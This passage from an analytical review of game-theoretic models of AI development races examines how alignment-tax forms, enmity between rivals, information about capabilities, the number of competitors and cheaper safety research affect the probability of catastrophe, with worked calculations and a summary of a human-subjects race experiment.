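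General progress has a much larger effect. If both states have a paused score of 2, the boost from racing is 0.3 for each. The cost at which a state will pause against a racing rival then rises from 8.9 to about 53, while the cost at which it will keep to a mutual pause rises only from 1.6 to 2.2. Under the original additive boost, neither threshold would change. So with a proportional tax, progress makes a mutual pause slightly harder to keep but makes pausing alone much harder.

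### What people do when they fall behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (July 2026) offers some evidence about how real people respond to a lead. The researchers recruited 471 people online, of whom 340 completed the experiment, and paired them as rival technology companies. Every round, each participant chose safe or unsafe development. A safe choice moved their company forward 1 step, and an unsafe choice moved it 1.5.

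Unsafe development also earned more in each round. Against a safe rival, it earned 2.4 units, compared with 1 for safe development. Against an unsafe rival, it earned 2 units, compared with 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds and then had a 20 per cent chance of ending after each one. Whoever had taken more steps by the end won 100 units, worth £2.

The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The probability of a setback was the group's maximum, set at 10, 60 or 90 per cent, multiplied by the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen unsafe development. From the second round on, participants chose unsafe development 64 per cent of the time in the 10 per cent group and 56 per cent of the time in each of the other two. Contrary to what the researchers had predicted, the 90 per cent group was no safer than the 60 per cent group.

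The result about falling behind comes from an exploratory analysis of 2,888 decisions and is narrower than the title suggests. When both participants had chosen safe development in the previous round, each extra step of lead lowered the odds of an unsafe choice by about 26 per cent. This estimate is barely statistically significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant when the analysis leaves out participants' first-round choices (p = 0.113).

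If a participant had just chosen unsafe development while the rival chose safe, the estimated effect is the opposite, with each extra step of lead raising the odds of another unsafe choice by about 19 per cent. A single estimate of the effect of position across all histories was small and not significant at the 5 per cent level.

The rival's last move was a better predictor. For a participant in an average position who had just played safe, the odds of an unsafe choice were about 80 per cent higher if the rival's last move was unsafe. The researchers warn against reading any of these estimates as causal. Participants got ahead by choosing unsafe development, so the leaders included many who were inclined to choose it anyway.

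The rules imply an additive tax on a company's position, since a safe round advances the company half a step less than an unsafe one, whether it has taken 5 steps or 50. A company that leads an unsafe rival by one step can therefore play one safe round and still lead by half a step. The company with the most steps always wins, as in Armstrong and colleagues' race.

But the experiment can't show whether people respond differently to a proportional tax. Every company had the same two speeds, so the half step lost by choosing safety was also a third of the unsafe speed for everyone. A follow-up could let one company move 2 steps safely or 3 unsafely, instead of 1 or 1.5. Safety would then slow the faster company by a whole step and the slower one by half a step, and researchers could test whether the faster company takes less care.

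### Whose safety?

The claim that a lead makes a race safer could be about the leader, the laggard or the race as a whole. In the additive example, as the leader's capability rises from 1 to 2, its safety rises from 0.80 to 1 and the laggard's falls from 0.80 to 0.41. The safety of the race, which is the winner's average safety, rises from 0.80 to 0.98. Under the proportional tax, a small lead lowers all three. When the leader's capability is 1.1, the leader's safety is 0.79, the laggard's is 0.74 and the race's is 0.77.

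Judging the race requires both teams' safety levels and each team's chance of winning. In both examples, someone who looked only at the laggard would conclude that the lead had made the race more dangerous. Looking only at the leader would miss the risk from the laggard, which is most of the total in both examples when the leader's capability is 2.

The laggard matters more if its system can cause a disaster even when it loses. Emery-Xu and colleagues model this by giving the winner's precautions a weight between a half and 1, and the loser's the rest. They find that the race becomes more dangerous as the loser's weight grows, partly because each state then gets less of the benefit of its own precautions.

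If we give the winner and the laggard equal weight in the additive example, the disaster risk is 0.60 at parity and with a lead of 0.1, 0.55 with a lead of 0.5, and 0.50 with a lead of 1. When only the winner matters, the risk with a lead of 1 is 0.02. With a lead of 0.5 or 1, the laggard takes no precautions. A lead therefore offers little protection if a losing developer keeps running its own dangerous systems.

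*Cooperating against Catastrophe* assumes the opposite. In its model, risk depends only on how far the most capable firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle, so the follower adds no risk. In the equilibrium where firms slow down, the follower develops at full speed until it catches up, while the leader can hold back.

The follower still affects the risk, because the leader's choice depends on what it expects the follower to do. In one example, the leader starts 0.1 ahead, exactly at the limit of what is safe. It is willing to wait for the follower if it expects the follower to slow down after catching up. If it expects the follower to keep racing, it races at once, because racing is worth 0.3448 to it and waiting is worth 0.3396.

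## Does more enmity make the race more dangerous?

In almost every version of the race, teams take less care as enmity rises. The size of this effect depends on the form of the alignment tax, and the effect disappears if no other team gains the chance of winning that a careful team gives up.

Enmity, e, is how much worse a rival's safe victory is for a team than its own. Emery-Xu and colleagues point out that it can be high because two states are old rivals, or simply because the technology gives its owner a large advantage. They presume that the United States would have taken fewer risks with the atomic bomb if its competitor had been Britain rather than Germany. They also expect even bitter rivals to cut few corners on a new fighter jet, because coming second would do them little harm.

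### Why enmity lowers safety

Suppose two teams both have a safety level of 0.8, and one can take an extra precaution that shifts 5 percentage points of its chance of winning to the other. At e = 0.5, the team values its own victory at 0.8 and its rival's at 0.4, so the shift lowers its expected payoff by 0.05 × (0.8 − 0.4) = 0.02. At e = 1, it places no value on a rival victory, so the loss is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The benefit of the precaution, a safer victory if the team wins, is the same in both cases.

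This argument requires only that a team's precautions raise its rival's chance of winning. This is true under the additive and proportional taxes, and under the win-probability tax if the chance a team loses goes to its rival. The table shows how much the leader's safety falls, or each team's if the two are equal. The rows use different parameters, so only the changes can be compared between them.

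| Race | Safety at e = 0.5 | Safety at e = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Additive, no luck (lead 0.3, τ = 1) | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Proportional, no luck (r = 0.5, τ = 1) | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Additive, difference form (equal teams, m = 5, τ = 0.8) | 1 | 0.50 |
| Proportional, ratio form (equal teams, m = 5, τ = 0.8) | 0.56 | 0.36 |
| Win-probability, rival gets the lost chance (leader's chance 0.8, τ = 1) | 0.88 | 0.63 |
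| Win-probability, nobody gets it (τ = 1, v = 0) | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the first row, the leader's safety is Δ/(τe), so doubling enmity halves it, unless the leader was already at the maximum of 1.

Under the proportional tax, more enmity reduces the leader's safety more when the race is closer. When τ = 1, raising enmity e from 0.5 to 1 cuts the leader's safety by 45 per cent if the laggard is 90 per cent as capable as the leader, and by only 5 per cent if it is 10 per cent as capable. More enmity makes the laggard abandon its precautions, but a weak laggard gains little by this because those precautions use up only a share of its small capability.

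On average, enmity therefore increases the risk more under the additive tax than under the proportional tax. If each team's capability is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, and τ = 1, Armstrong and colleagues' formula for the additive tax gives a disaster risk of 0.10 at e = 0.1 and 0.67 at e = 1. We calculate that the risk under the proportional tax rises from 0.17 to 0.50.

When luck helps decide the winner, the earlier condition for the best safety level needs one change. At maximum enmity, a team that loses a victory loses its whole value. Below that, it loses only the difference between its own victory and its rival's:

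(s₁ − (1 − e)s₂) × h × (rival's chance of winning) = 1

For equal teams, this simplifies to e × s × h = 2. With an additive tax and the difference form, h is constant, so safety halves when enmity doubles. With a proportional tax and the ratio form, h falls as teams give up precautions, so safety falls by only about a third.

Under a win-probability tax, if the chance of winning that a team gives up for safety goes to its rival, enmity matters only when one team is ahead. With τ = 1, two equal teams choose complete safety at every level of enmity (e) up to 1, but a leader with an 80 per cent chance of winning becomes less careful once e exceeds 0.25. The disaster risk is then 0.04 at e = 0.5 and 0.19 at e = 1. If the teams instead rerun the race until someone wins, enmity also makes equal teams less careful. With τ = 1, they choose a safety level of 0.8 at e = 0.5 and 0.67 at e = 1.

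### Enmity, luck and the cost of disaster

Decisiveness changes where enmity does its damage. For equal teams with an additive tax, the difference form and τ = 1, we calculate these disaster risks:

| Decisiveness | e = 0.1 | e = 0.5 | e = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| m = 5 | 0 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| m = 20 | 0 | 0.8 | 0.9 |

In the more decisive race, most of the increase in danger comes before enmity reaches 0.5. Emery-Xu and colleagues find the same pattern in simulations where states know each other's capabilities. A highly decisive race can become extremely dangerous while enmity is still low, and the effect is stronger if the loser's system can also cause a disaster.

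In Gan's model, the gap between winning and losing is purely commercial. A losing laboratory keeps a quarter of what the winner has, which corresponds to an enmity of 0.75. Gan calculates that halving the contest's sensitivity to arrival dates would cut the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 49 per cent. The incentive to race depends on that sensitivity multiplied by the prize's share of the industry's value, so halving the prize's share would have the same effect. By our calculation, that means reducing enmity from 0.75 to 0.5.

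A worse disaster can have the same effect as less enmity. Roussel and colleagues use a winner's advantage, W, which includes hostility, and a separate cost of catastrophe, C. If we rescale their payoffs so that a disaster is worth 0 and a safe victory is worth 1, the two combine into one number:

e = W / (1 + C)

When the states are equal and uncertainty is at its lower level, a mutual pause is stable if this number is at most 0.39. A state will pause while its rival races only if the number is at most 0.10. Reducing W from 1 to 0.7 therefore lowers the catastrophe cost needed for a stable mutual pause from 1.6 to 0.8, and the cost needed for a state to pause alone from 8.9 to 5.9.

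In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, the cost of a disaster has no effect on when developers deploy AGI, because a disaster is equally likely whichever developer deploys and harms both equally. The cost does matter in Roussel and colleagues' model, because a state that pauses and still wins causes no disaster.

Both models imply that a smaller gap between winning and losing encourages restraint. In *Strategic Preemption*, a developer deploys once AGI is worth at least

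I / ((1 − 2S)π)

where I is the cost of deployment, π is the probability that the system is safe, and S is the loser's share of the prize. With I = 1 and π = 0.5, raising the loser's share from nothing to a quarter doubles this threshold from 2 to 4.

Stafford and colleagues find that most parameters in their model can raise or lower the risk, depending on the others, but more enmity either raises it or has no effect.

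### Two exceptions in a race without luck

When luck plays no part in the race, the formulas above describe the safest of several equilibria. In the least safe one, the laggard takes no precautions and enmity does not affect the leader's safety, which is Δ/τ under the additive tax and (1 − r)/τ under the proportional tax.

With a lead of 0.3 and τ = 1, even two teams with no enmity could end up with a leader's safety of only 0.3. If the leader were more careful, it would lose to a reckless rival. The laggard has no reason to change either, since it can't win and is just as happy if the leader wins.

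More enmity therefore lowers the maximum safety in this race but leaves the minimum unchanged. At e = 0.3, the leader's safety could settle anywhere from 0.3 to 1, while at e = 1 it can only be 0.3. Reducing enmity might not make the race any safer if the laggard stays reckless. This exception disappears when luck affects the outcome.

The other exception is enmity above 1, which Stafford and colleagues also leave out. Without luck, raising enmity past 1 changes nothing, because the laggard has already abandoned all its precautions at e = 1 and the leader has already allowed for this.

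When luck affects who wins, equal teams still take some precautions, so more enmity can make them less safe. In the additive example from the first table, their safety falls from 0.5 to 0.25 as enmity rises from e = 1 to e = 2. Under a win-probability tax with τ = 1, where the rival gains the chance of winning that a team gives up, the same rise in enmity reduces their safety from 1 (complete safety) to 0.5.

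### Could enmity make teams hold back?

A race between enemies might be so dangerous that one of them prefers to give up. Emery-Xu and colleagues leave this option out of their model but suggest it as an extension. In Stafford and colleagues' model, a laggard whose early technology is weak enough waits for a better version, however high enmity is. In that case, more enmity doesn't lower the risk.

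We tested this by letting either of two equal teams withdraw before choosing safety levels. The remaining team then wins unopposed and can be completely safe, so a team that withdraws gets 1 − e. The table uses the additive tax and the difference form, with m = 10 and τ = 0.8.

| Enmity | Safety if both race | Value of racing | Value of withdrawing | Disaster risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.17 |
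| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.38 | 0.50 | 0, if one withdraws |
| 0.9 | 0.28 | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.72 |

More enmity (e) can lower the risk of disaster, but only in the middle of the range. At e = 0.3, racing is slightly better for a team than withdrawing. At e = 0.5, the team would rather lose safely than join a race that ends in disaster half the time. At e = 0.9, it considers its rival's victory so bad that it races anyway.

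Even there, the teams have to agree on who withdraws, and each would prefer the other to do it. If they can't agree, and both withdrawing is worth nothing, then in the equilibrium where each team chooses at random, both race 79 per cent of the time. The disaster risk is then 0.40, higher than at e = 0.3.

Retaliation could also reverse the effect. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can respond to each other's speed over time. A firm's profit rises with its own capability at a rate α and falls with its rival's at a rate β, so β is similar to enmity. If the rate of disaster is constant whenever capability exceeds the safe limit, two level firms can sustain a safe pace when that rate is at least

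(1 − g)(α − β)

where g is the speed of safety progress. A higher β makes this condition easier to meet. With α = 2, g = 0.5 and a disaster rate of 0.4, the firms can't sustain a safe pace at β = 1, where the minimum is 0.5. They can at β = 1.5, where it is 0.25.

We infer from the paper's theorem that greater enmity makes restraint possible. If one firm speeds up, the other will follow, and both gain less from a mutual race when each firm's progress harms the other more. But a permanent race is also an equilibrium at both values of β, so greater enmity doesn't guarantee restraint.

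Nuclear deterrence depends on a similar threat, since a country that strikes first risks retaliation and can preserve the peace by holding back. *Strategic Preemption* argues that an AGI race has no equivalent, because a country that waits still suffers if its rival's system causes a disaster, and can't retaliate if that system works.

Sabotage might supply the missing threat. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) discusses a proposal for states to deter each other by threatening to sabotage AI projects. It notes that mutual deterrence would slow both sides, but warns of military escalation. According to *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), such threats require clear limits that states can monitor. Security at AI projects must also be weak enough for states to see and sabotage each other's work, but strong enough to keep out other groups.

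Enmity could make a threat of sabotage more credible. Suppose a world without the new system is worth 0.8 to a state, and sabotage would reduce its payoff by 0.1. The state would then get 0.7 by stopping a rival's safe victory and 1 − e by allowing it, where e is enmity, so it would carry out the threat only if enmity exceeded 0.3. In a model that included sabotage, raising enmity past 0.3 could therefore reduce the danger, provided that the threat stopped the race and didn't start a war.

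The effect could reverse even without threats if a precaution made the rival less likely to win. Tighter security around an AI model, for example, might slow its developer down but also prevent a rival from stealing it. A developer would then value the precaution more as enmity rose. The three taxes can't represent such a precaution, because under all of them a team's safety either raises its rival's chances of winning or leaves them unchanged.

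## Do better information and more competitors raise the risk?

Armstrong and colleagues found that a race is safest when no team knows anyone's capability, even its own, and that extra teams usually add danger. If the alignment tax is proportional, a team learning its own capability may not make the race more dangerous, and extra teams do more harm. The effect of extra teams also depends on whether a losing team can cause a disaster and on whether newcomers bring their own resources.

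### What the teams know

Armstrong and colleagues compare this complete ignorance with public information and with private information, where each team knows only its own capability. They think complete ignorance is close to the real situation in AI research. Laboratories know what staff and money they have, but not how hard the problem is or which route will work.

Suppose two ignorant teams have capabilities between 0 and 1, with e = 1 and an additive tax of τ = 1. If both choose a safety level of 0.6, each wins safely with probability 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. A team that cuts its safety to 0.59 wins about 51 per cent of the time, which raises that probability slightly, to 0.301. If both choose 0.5, the same cut no longer pays. With n teams and capabilities between 0 and μ, the solution is

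safety = μ / (nτe), with a maximum of 1

Each team now learns its own capability, x, but not its rival's. At maximum enmity, this race is a first-price auction, in which the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. A team's capability corresponds to the prize's value to a bidder, and its score corresponds to the bid. The difference between the two, which a winning bidder would keep as profit, is the team's safety. A higher score makes the team more likely to win but leaves it with less safety.

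In the standard solution with two bidders, each bids half of its valuation. A team with capability 0.6 therefore chooses a score of 0.3 and a safety level of 0.3. Its rival's score is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.5, so the team wins 60 per cent of the time and wins safely with probability 0.18. If it moved its safety to 0.2 or 0.4, that probability would fall to 0.16. With n teams, each keeps one nth of its capability for safety:

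safety = x / (nτ), with a maximum of 1

When τ = 1, this is the solution of Armstrong and colleagues at e = 1.

Under a proportional tax, the auction is the same, and each team still gives up one nth of its capability. But a unit of safety now costs τx instead of τ, so a weak team pays less for it. Dividing x/n by τx gives our own counterpart:

safety = 1 / (nτ), with a maximum of 1

Every team chooses the same safety level, whatever its capability. A team that doesn't know its capability therefore has no reason to choose differently.

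The table gives the disaster risk for two teams. The additive rows use the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues, and the proportional rows are our calculations.

| Race | Know nobody's capability | Know their own | Know everybody's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, μ = 1, τ = 1, e = 1 | 0.50 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Additive, μ = 2, τ = 1, e = 1 | 0 | 0.33 | 0.42 |
| Additive, μ = 1, τ = 1, e = 0.1 | 0 | 0.39 | 0.10 |
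| Proportional, τ = 0.8, e = 1 | 0.375 | 0.375 | 0.40 |
| Proportional, τ = 0.8, e = 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0.09 |

### Why knowledge can be dangerous

In the first row, teams that don't know their own capabilities choose a safety level of 0.5. When they do know, all but the strongest possible team choose a lower level. A team that learns it is weak will rarely win, so it loses little by making its victories less safe. It therefore cuts its precautions, and slightly stronger teams must then cut theirs to stay ahead.

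The proportional tax removes this effect because weak teams give up less capability for the same level of safety. It removes the effect completely only because capabilities start at 0 and every value is equally likely. If capabilities lie between 1 and 2 instead, with τ = 0.8 and e = 1, we calculate that learning one's own capability raises the risk from 0.69 to 0.76. Even the weakest team must then give up substantial capability to be safe, though it has almost no chance of winning.

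Learning the rival's capability as well makes no difference in the first row, and auction theory explains why. When capabilities are public and e = 1, the leader only has to match the laggard's full capability, so it can use its whole lead for safety. This is a second-price auction, where the winner pays the runner-up's bid. A winner with a given valuation pays the same average price in both auctions (revenue equivalence), so the leader has the same average amount left for safety in both races.

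The equality fails when some leads are larger than complete safety requires. With μ = 2 and τ = 1, a leader that is 1.5 ahead needs only 1 of that lead to be completely safe, and the remaining 0.5 can't offset the danger of a close race. Under private information, a team can't see whether the race is close, so its safety varies less. At maximum enmity, the fact that safety can't rise above complete safety explains the whole difference between private and public information under both taxes.

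Armstrong and colleagues note that public information can be the safer of the two when enmity and μ are both low, as in the third row. They suggest encouraging teams to share what they know in such races and keep it secret in others, although secrecy could make it harder to build the trust an agreement needs.

The argument for sharing information depends on the tax being additive. A trailing team that hardly minds losing keeps most of its precautions, but these hold it back less under a proportional tax. By our calculation, if the tax is proportional and capabilities are uniformly distributed from 0, public information is never safer than private information, whatever the level of enmity or number of teams.

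### Information when luck matters

Emery-Xu and colleagues keep the additive tax in their race model but add luck. They prove that ignorance is still at least as safe as private information. Whether private or public information is safer depends on decisiveness, m. With μ = 1.44 and enmity of 0.9, public information is more dangerous than private information only when m is above about 6.

That is already a fairly decisive race. The average gap between two capabilities is 0.48 at this μ, and at m = 6 such a gap gives the stronger state a 95 per cent chance of winning if both take the same precautions. In less decisive races, it is safer for states to know where they stand.

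Emery-Xu and colleagues explain the switch by comparing how states respond to luck. Under public information, most of the danger comes from close races, where a small cut in safety greatly improves a state's odds of winning if m is high. As m falls, such cuts are no longer worthwhile, and both states quickly become more careful. Under private information, most of the danger comes from states that know they are weak, and their choices change more slowly as m falls.

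When luck plays no part in the race, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give almost exactly the same risk, 0.49, for private and public information at these settings. The extra risk from public information in this example therefore appears in races that are decisive but still involve some luck, and it does not keep growing with m.

The historical evidence is mixed. In 1957, Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by rapidly building missiles, and by 1961 it had 40 intercontinental missiles to the Soviet Union's 4. Emery-Xu and colleagues interpret this as a race with private information, in which a state that thinks it is weak takes more risks.

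But the Americans were wrong about their rival, whereas nobody in the model holds false beliefs. The build-up also consisted largely of producing more missiles, which Emery-Xu and colleagues distinguish from a race to be first with a new technology. Their example of South Africa is more relevant. The country secretly assembled a nuclear weapon in 1979 and five more by 1990, without provoking its rivals to speed up.

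### Information about behaviour and safety

These results concern capability. A developer might also want to know whether its rival has stopped, and that information has a different effect.

In the August 2026 version of Fudenberg and Koh's model, there is a random delay before each of two firms learns that the other has stopped. If the delay is long enough on average, a firm gains little by stopping first, because its rival will keep racing for a long time before it finds out. Both firms may then race until a disaster occurs, which can't happen in equilibrium if each firm learns immediately that the other has stopped. Under a condition on long-run payoffs, a short enough average delay rules out endless racing.

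Faster detection may also tempt a firm to keep going until it confirms that its rival has stopped, since it will soon find out. Fudenberg and Koh find that this matters when each firm suspects that the other might never stop. At intermediate levels of trust, an equilibrium in which both firms stop early can disappear as detection gets faster, then return once detection is very fast.

A rival's progress can also reveal whether the technology is safe. Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026), in *AI Safety and Competition*, model two firms that can deploy an AI system now, or test it privately and decide later. Early deployment wins a larger market share and shows everyone whether the system is safe. If private tests are precise, the firms may deploy too early for fear of losing the market. If the tests are imprecise and the two systems are very similar, each firm may wait for the other to deploy first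 and reveal whether the systems are safe. Competition can then lead the firms to deploy early less often than they would if they decided jointly.

An argument for keeping capabilities secret therefore gives little reason to oppose inspections. An inspector could confirm that a developer has paused, or publish test results about a shared danger, without ranking the competitors.

### From two teams to five

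Armstrong and colleagues find that adding teams makes the race more dangerous when teams know every team's capability or none, not even their own. When teams know only their own capability, adding teams raises the risk at low μ but lowers it at high μ. The table shows how the disaster risk changes from two teams to five at maximum enmity. We added the proportional row.

| Race | Know nobody's capability | Know their own | Know everybody's |
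|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, μ = 1, τ = 1 | 0.50 to 0.80 | 0.67 to 0.83 | 0.67 to 0.83 |
| Additive, μ = 10, τ = 1 | 0 to 0 | 0.013 to 0.005 | 0.10 to 0.22 |
| Proportional, τ = 0.8 | 0.375 to 0.75 | 0.375 to 0.75 | 0.40 to 0.75 |

The risk in the second row falls from 1.3 to 0.5 per cent because the winner among five teams tends to be more capable than the winner between two. With two teams, a team is completely safe if its capability is at least 2. A disaster is possible only if both teams are below that level, which happens 4 per cent of the time, and the winner's risk then averages one third. With five teams, the threshold rises to 5, but all five must be below it, which happens only 3.1 per cent of the time, and the winner's risk then averages one sixth.

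Under a proportional tax, a strong winner is no safer than a weak one, so nothing offsets the effect of extra teams, which still force everyone to bid more of their capability. Going from two teams to five cuts the share of capability each team keeps for safety from a half to a fifth, so with τ = 0.8 the safety level falls from 0.625 to 0.25. A higher μ again makes no difference.

Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. They add that splitting teams up would help only in very specific situations, and only if the new teams could somehow forget each other's capabilities. Under the proportional tax in this example, splitting teams up would not help even then.

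The result depends on how capability is distributed. If it is uniformly distributed, five teams are likely to include two strong ones that are close together. Suppose instead that each doubling of capability halves the share of teams that reach it, so a few teams are far ahead of the rest. The ratio of the second team's capability to the top team's is then equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1, however many teams compete. If capabilities are public, with a proportional tax of 0.8 and e = 1, we calculate a risk of 0.40 for both two teams and five.

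### When two competitors are the worst case

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) reaches the opposite conclusion about crowded races. In its model, a race between two developers is more dangerous than a race between three, five or ten, as long as the developers don't value winning more than they fear a catastrophe.

Each developer decides how tightly to restrict its own system. Looser restrictions make the system stronger, and a ratio-form contest then decides who wins the prize. But if any system exceeds an unknown level of strength, it causes a catastrophe for everyone, whether or not its developer would have won.

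A catastrophe is worth −1, a safe loss 0 and a safe win π. If we rescale these payoffs so that a catastrophe is worth 0 and a safe win is worth 1, enmity is π / (1 + π). Enmity is about 0.09 at π = 0.1 and 0.5 at π = 1.

In equilibrium, every developer chooses the same restrictions, even if they value the prize differently. A developer with the weaker system can loosen its restrictions and improve its chances of winning without adding any risk, because its rival's system already determines the danger. Complete recklessness is therefore always an equilibrium, but Polborn concentrates on the safest equilibrium.

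In a worked example, the probability of catastrophe rises in proportion to the strongest system's strength. If we write n for the number of developers and m for decisiveness, the risk in the safest equilibrium is

1 / (1 + n(n + π) / ((n − 1)mπ))

unless it reaches the maximum that the technology allows. With π = 0.1 and m = 3, it is 6.7 per cent for two developers and 4.5 per cent for five. With m = 30, it is 42 and 32 per cent. A single developer would take no risk, since it wins the prize anyway.

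This example closely resembles the races in earlier sections. If safety, s, is one minus the probability of catastrophe, a system's strength is proportional to 1 − s. That is a proportional tax with τ = 1, in a ratio-form contest between equally capable teams. We can therefore change only who can cause the disaster. The first and third rows are our calculations for π = 0.1 and m = 3.

| Who can cause a disaster | 2 developers | 5 developers | 10 developers |
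|---|---|---|---|
| Only the winner | 12% | 18% | 20% |
| Any developer, with one shared danger level | 6.7% | 4.5% | 2.6% |
| Any developer, with independent risks | 13% | 21% | 23% |

In a more crowded race, a developer gains less by making its system stronger. Making it 1 per cent stronger raises the developer's chance of winning by 0.75 percentage points if there are two developers and by 0.27 if there are ten. When only the winner can cause a disaster, the extra danger also matters less to a developer that rarely wins. This effect is larger than the fall in the gain, so developers become more reckless. In Polborn's model, a developer with the strongest system bears the full extra danger whether it wins or loses, so only the gain shrinks and developers become more careful.

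In the third row, each system might fail for its own reasons, as in the base case of Jensen and colleagues' model. Each developer is exactly as careful as in the second row, but the total risk rises with more developers because there are more chances of failure. Two competitors are the worst case here only if the same hidden level of danger applies to everyone. A physical hazard could be shared in this way. If an atomic bomb could have ignited the atmosphere, as Teller feared, a second project using the same design would not have added a separate risk. A shared level of danger is less plausible if laboratories train different systems with different flaws.

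The result also depends on low enmity. Polborn proves it for π up to 1. At π = 1, a developer is indifferent between losing safely and an even chance of victory or catastrophe. We calculate from the formula that at π = 10, the risk is highest with four developers. At maximum enmity, each extra developer increases the risk.

Another condition is that newcomers are no more reckless than the developers already in the race, because the developer that values winning most determines how safe an equilibrium can be. If m is 3 and a third developer with π = 0.5 joins two with π = 0.1, the risk rises from 6.7 to 22 per cent by the same formula. A third developer with π = 0.1 would have lowered it.

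### Do newcomers bring their own resources?

A year later, Polborn and two co-authors published *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026), with a model in which more competitors do increase the danger. Firms in the model divide scarce resources between speed and safety. If the industry's total resources are fixed and more firms share them, a larger part goes to speed. AGI then arrives sooner and with a higher risk of doom.

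The model also has a critical number of firms, above which a firm's expected value from achieving AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. Wioletta Dziuda explains in an article by the University of Chicago's public policy school (UChicago Harris, 2026) that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it had stayed in the market, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving every firm more resources always brings AGI closer, but the effect on the risk of doom reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, extra resources can make development safer. Dziuda therefore suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain. A cautious public project is also beneficial in the model in some circumstances, because it can lead private firms to slow down.

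Splitting a fixed pool of resources among more teams gives each team more rivals and fewer resources. The form of the alignment tax determines the effect of having fewer resources. We can extend the earlier condition for the best safety level to n equal teams by replacing the rival's chance of winning with the rivals' combined chance, (n − 1)/n. The table gives each team's safety for e = 1, m = 5 and τ = 0.8.

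| Tax and contest | Two teams, x = 2 | Four teams, x = 2 | Four teams, x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Additive, difference | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Proportional, difference | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.33 |
| Additive, ratio | 0.71 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Proportional, ratio | 0.36 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

If two newcomers arrive with capabilities of their own, safety falls in every row. If the four teams instead share the original total capability of 4, the effect depends on the tax and the contest. Safety falls by almost two thirds with an additive tax and a ratio-form contest, because the same precautions take as much capability from a small team as from a large one, and the small team has less to begin with. Safety rises with a proportional tax and a difference-form contest, because a smaller team gives up fewer points for the same precautions. Breaking up a large laboratory could therefore make the race safer or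 more dangerous, even if only the winner can cause a disaster.

### How the danger is divided

Gan's model of the race for commercial leadership is closer to the middle column. Gan gives each new laboratory its own computing power and technology. A laboratory's main precaution is to slow down. Each month of delay multiplies its odds of beating a rival by the same factor, as an additive tax does in a difference-form contest.

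When there are more laboratories, each demands a larger benefit before it will accept a month of delay. With two laboratories, the month has to reduce cumulative hazard by 5.0 per cent. (Hazard is the rate at which a catastrophe occurs, and Gan adds it up over the whole race.) With three it has to save 8.3 per cent, and with four 10.6 per cent. The results for the whole race are:

| Laboratories | Computing power spent on capability research | Length of the race | Probability of catastrophe |
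|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| 3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| 4 or 5 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |

A laboratory can spend at most 95 per cent on research, because the model reserves 5 per cent for safety. The 75 per cent risk for three laboratories is an assumption, so the direction of these results is more informative than their size.

In Gan's model, as in Polborn's, a catastrophe at any laboratory harms all of them, but adding laboratories makes the race more dangerous rather than safer. In the main version of Gan's model, if all laboratories move at a given speed, the industry's total hazard is the same however many there are. When a fourth laboratory joins, each one's share of the hazard therefore falls from a third to a quarter. Each laboratory then adds less danger by speeding up, which weakens the restraint that makes a crowded race safer in Polborn's model.

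Gan also tries a version in which each laboratory has the same hazard regardless of how many others there are. The benefit a laboratory requires to delay by a month is then highest with three laboratories and falls as more join. We calculate from Gan's formula that this benefit is 7.5 per cent with two laboratories, 8.3 per cent with three and 7.5 per cent with five.

Each laboratory would therefore race exactly as hard against four competitors as against one. But hazards at separate laboratories add up, so the total hazard from five laboratories would be two and a half times that from two. In Gan's calculations for one to five laboratories, overall risk rises with each added laboratory, even where individual laboratories slow down.

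## Do cheaper safety and more computing power lower the risk?

If safety research lowers the alignment tax equally for every team, teams take more care under both the additive and the proportional tax. The risk can still rise if the research helps only the laggard, leads a team to join a race it would otherwise have avoided, or mainly makes the most powerful systems safer. The effect of more computing power depends on whether more capable systems need a larger share of that power for safety.

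### A lower tax for everyone

In the race without luck, the leader's safety is Δ/(τe) under the additive tax and (1 − r)/(τ(1 − (1 − e)r)) under the proportional tax. Halving τ therefore doubles the leader's safety in both cases, up to the maximum of 1. With a lead Δ of 0.3 and enmity e of 0.5, cutting an additive tax τ from 1 to 0.75 raises the leader's safety from 0.6 to 0.8. Because the leader always wins, the disaster risk falls from 40 to 20 per cent.

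The leader gives up 0.6 units of capability in both cases, and simply gets more safety for them. The same thing happens when luck affects who wins. Let k be a team's score after the tax. Under the additive tax, its safety is (x − k)/τ, so we can write the first team's payoff as

U₁ = [p₁(x₁ − k₁) + (1 − e)p₂(x₂ − k₂)] / τ

The chances of winning depend only on the scores, so τ divides the whole payoff and doesn't affect which score is best. When τ falls, each team therefore keeps its old score and becomes safer, until it reaches complete safety. The argument also works for the proportional tax, with 1 − k/x in place of x − k.

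### A lower tax for one team

This result requires both teams to benefit. If the leader's tax is τ₁ and the laggard's is τ₂, the steps that gave Δ/(τe) now give

leader's safety = Δ / (τ₁ − (1 − e)τ₂)

with complete safety if the formula gives more than 1 or the denominator is zero or negative. A lower tax for the laggard makes the denominator larger and the leader less safe.

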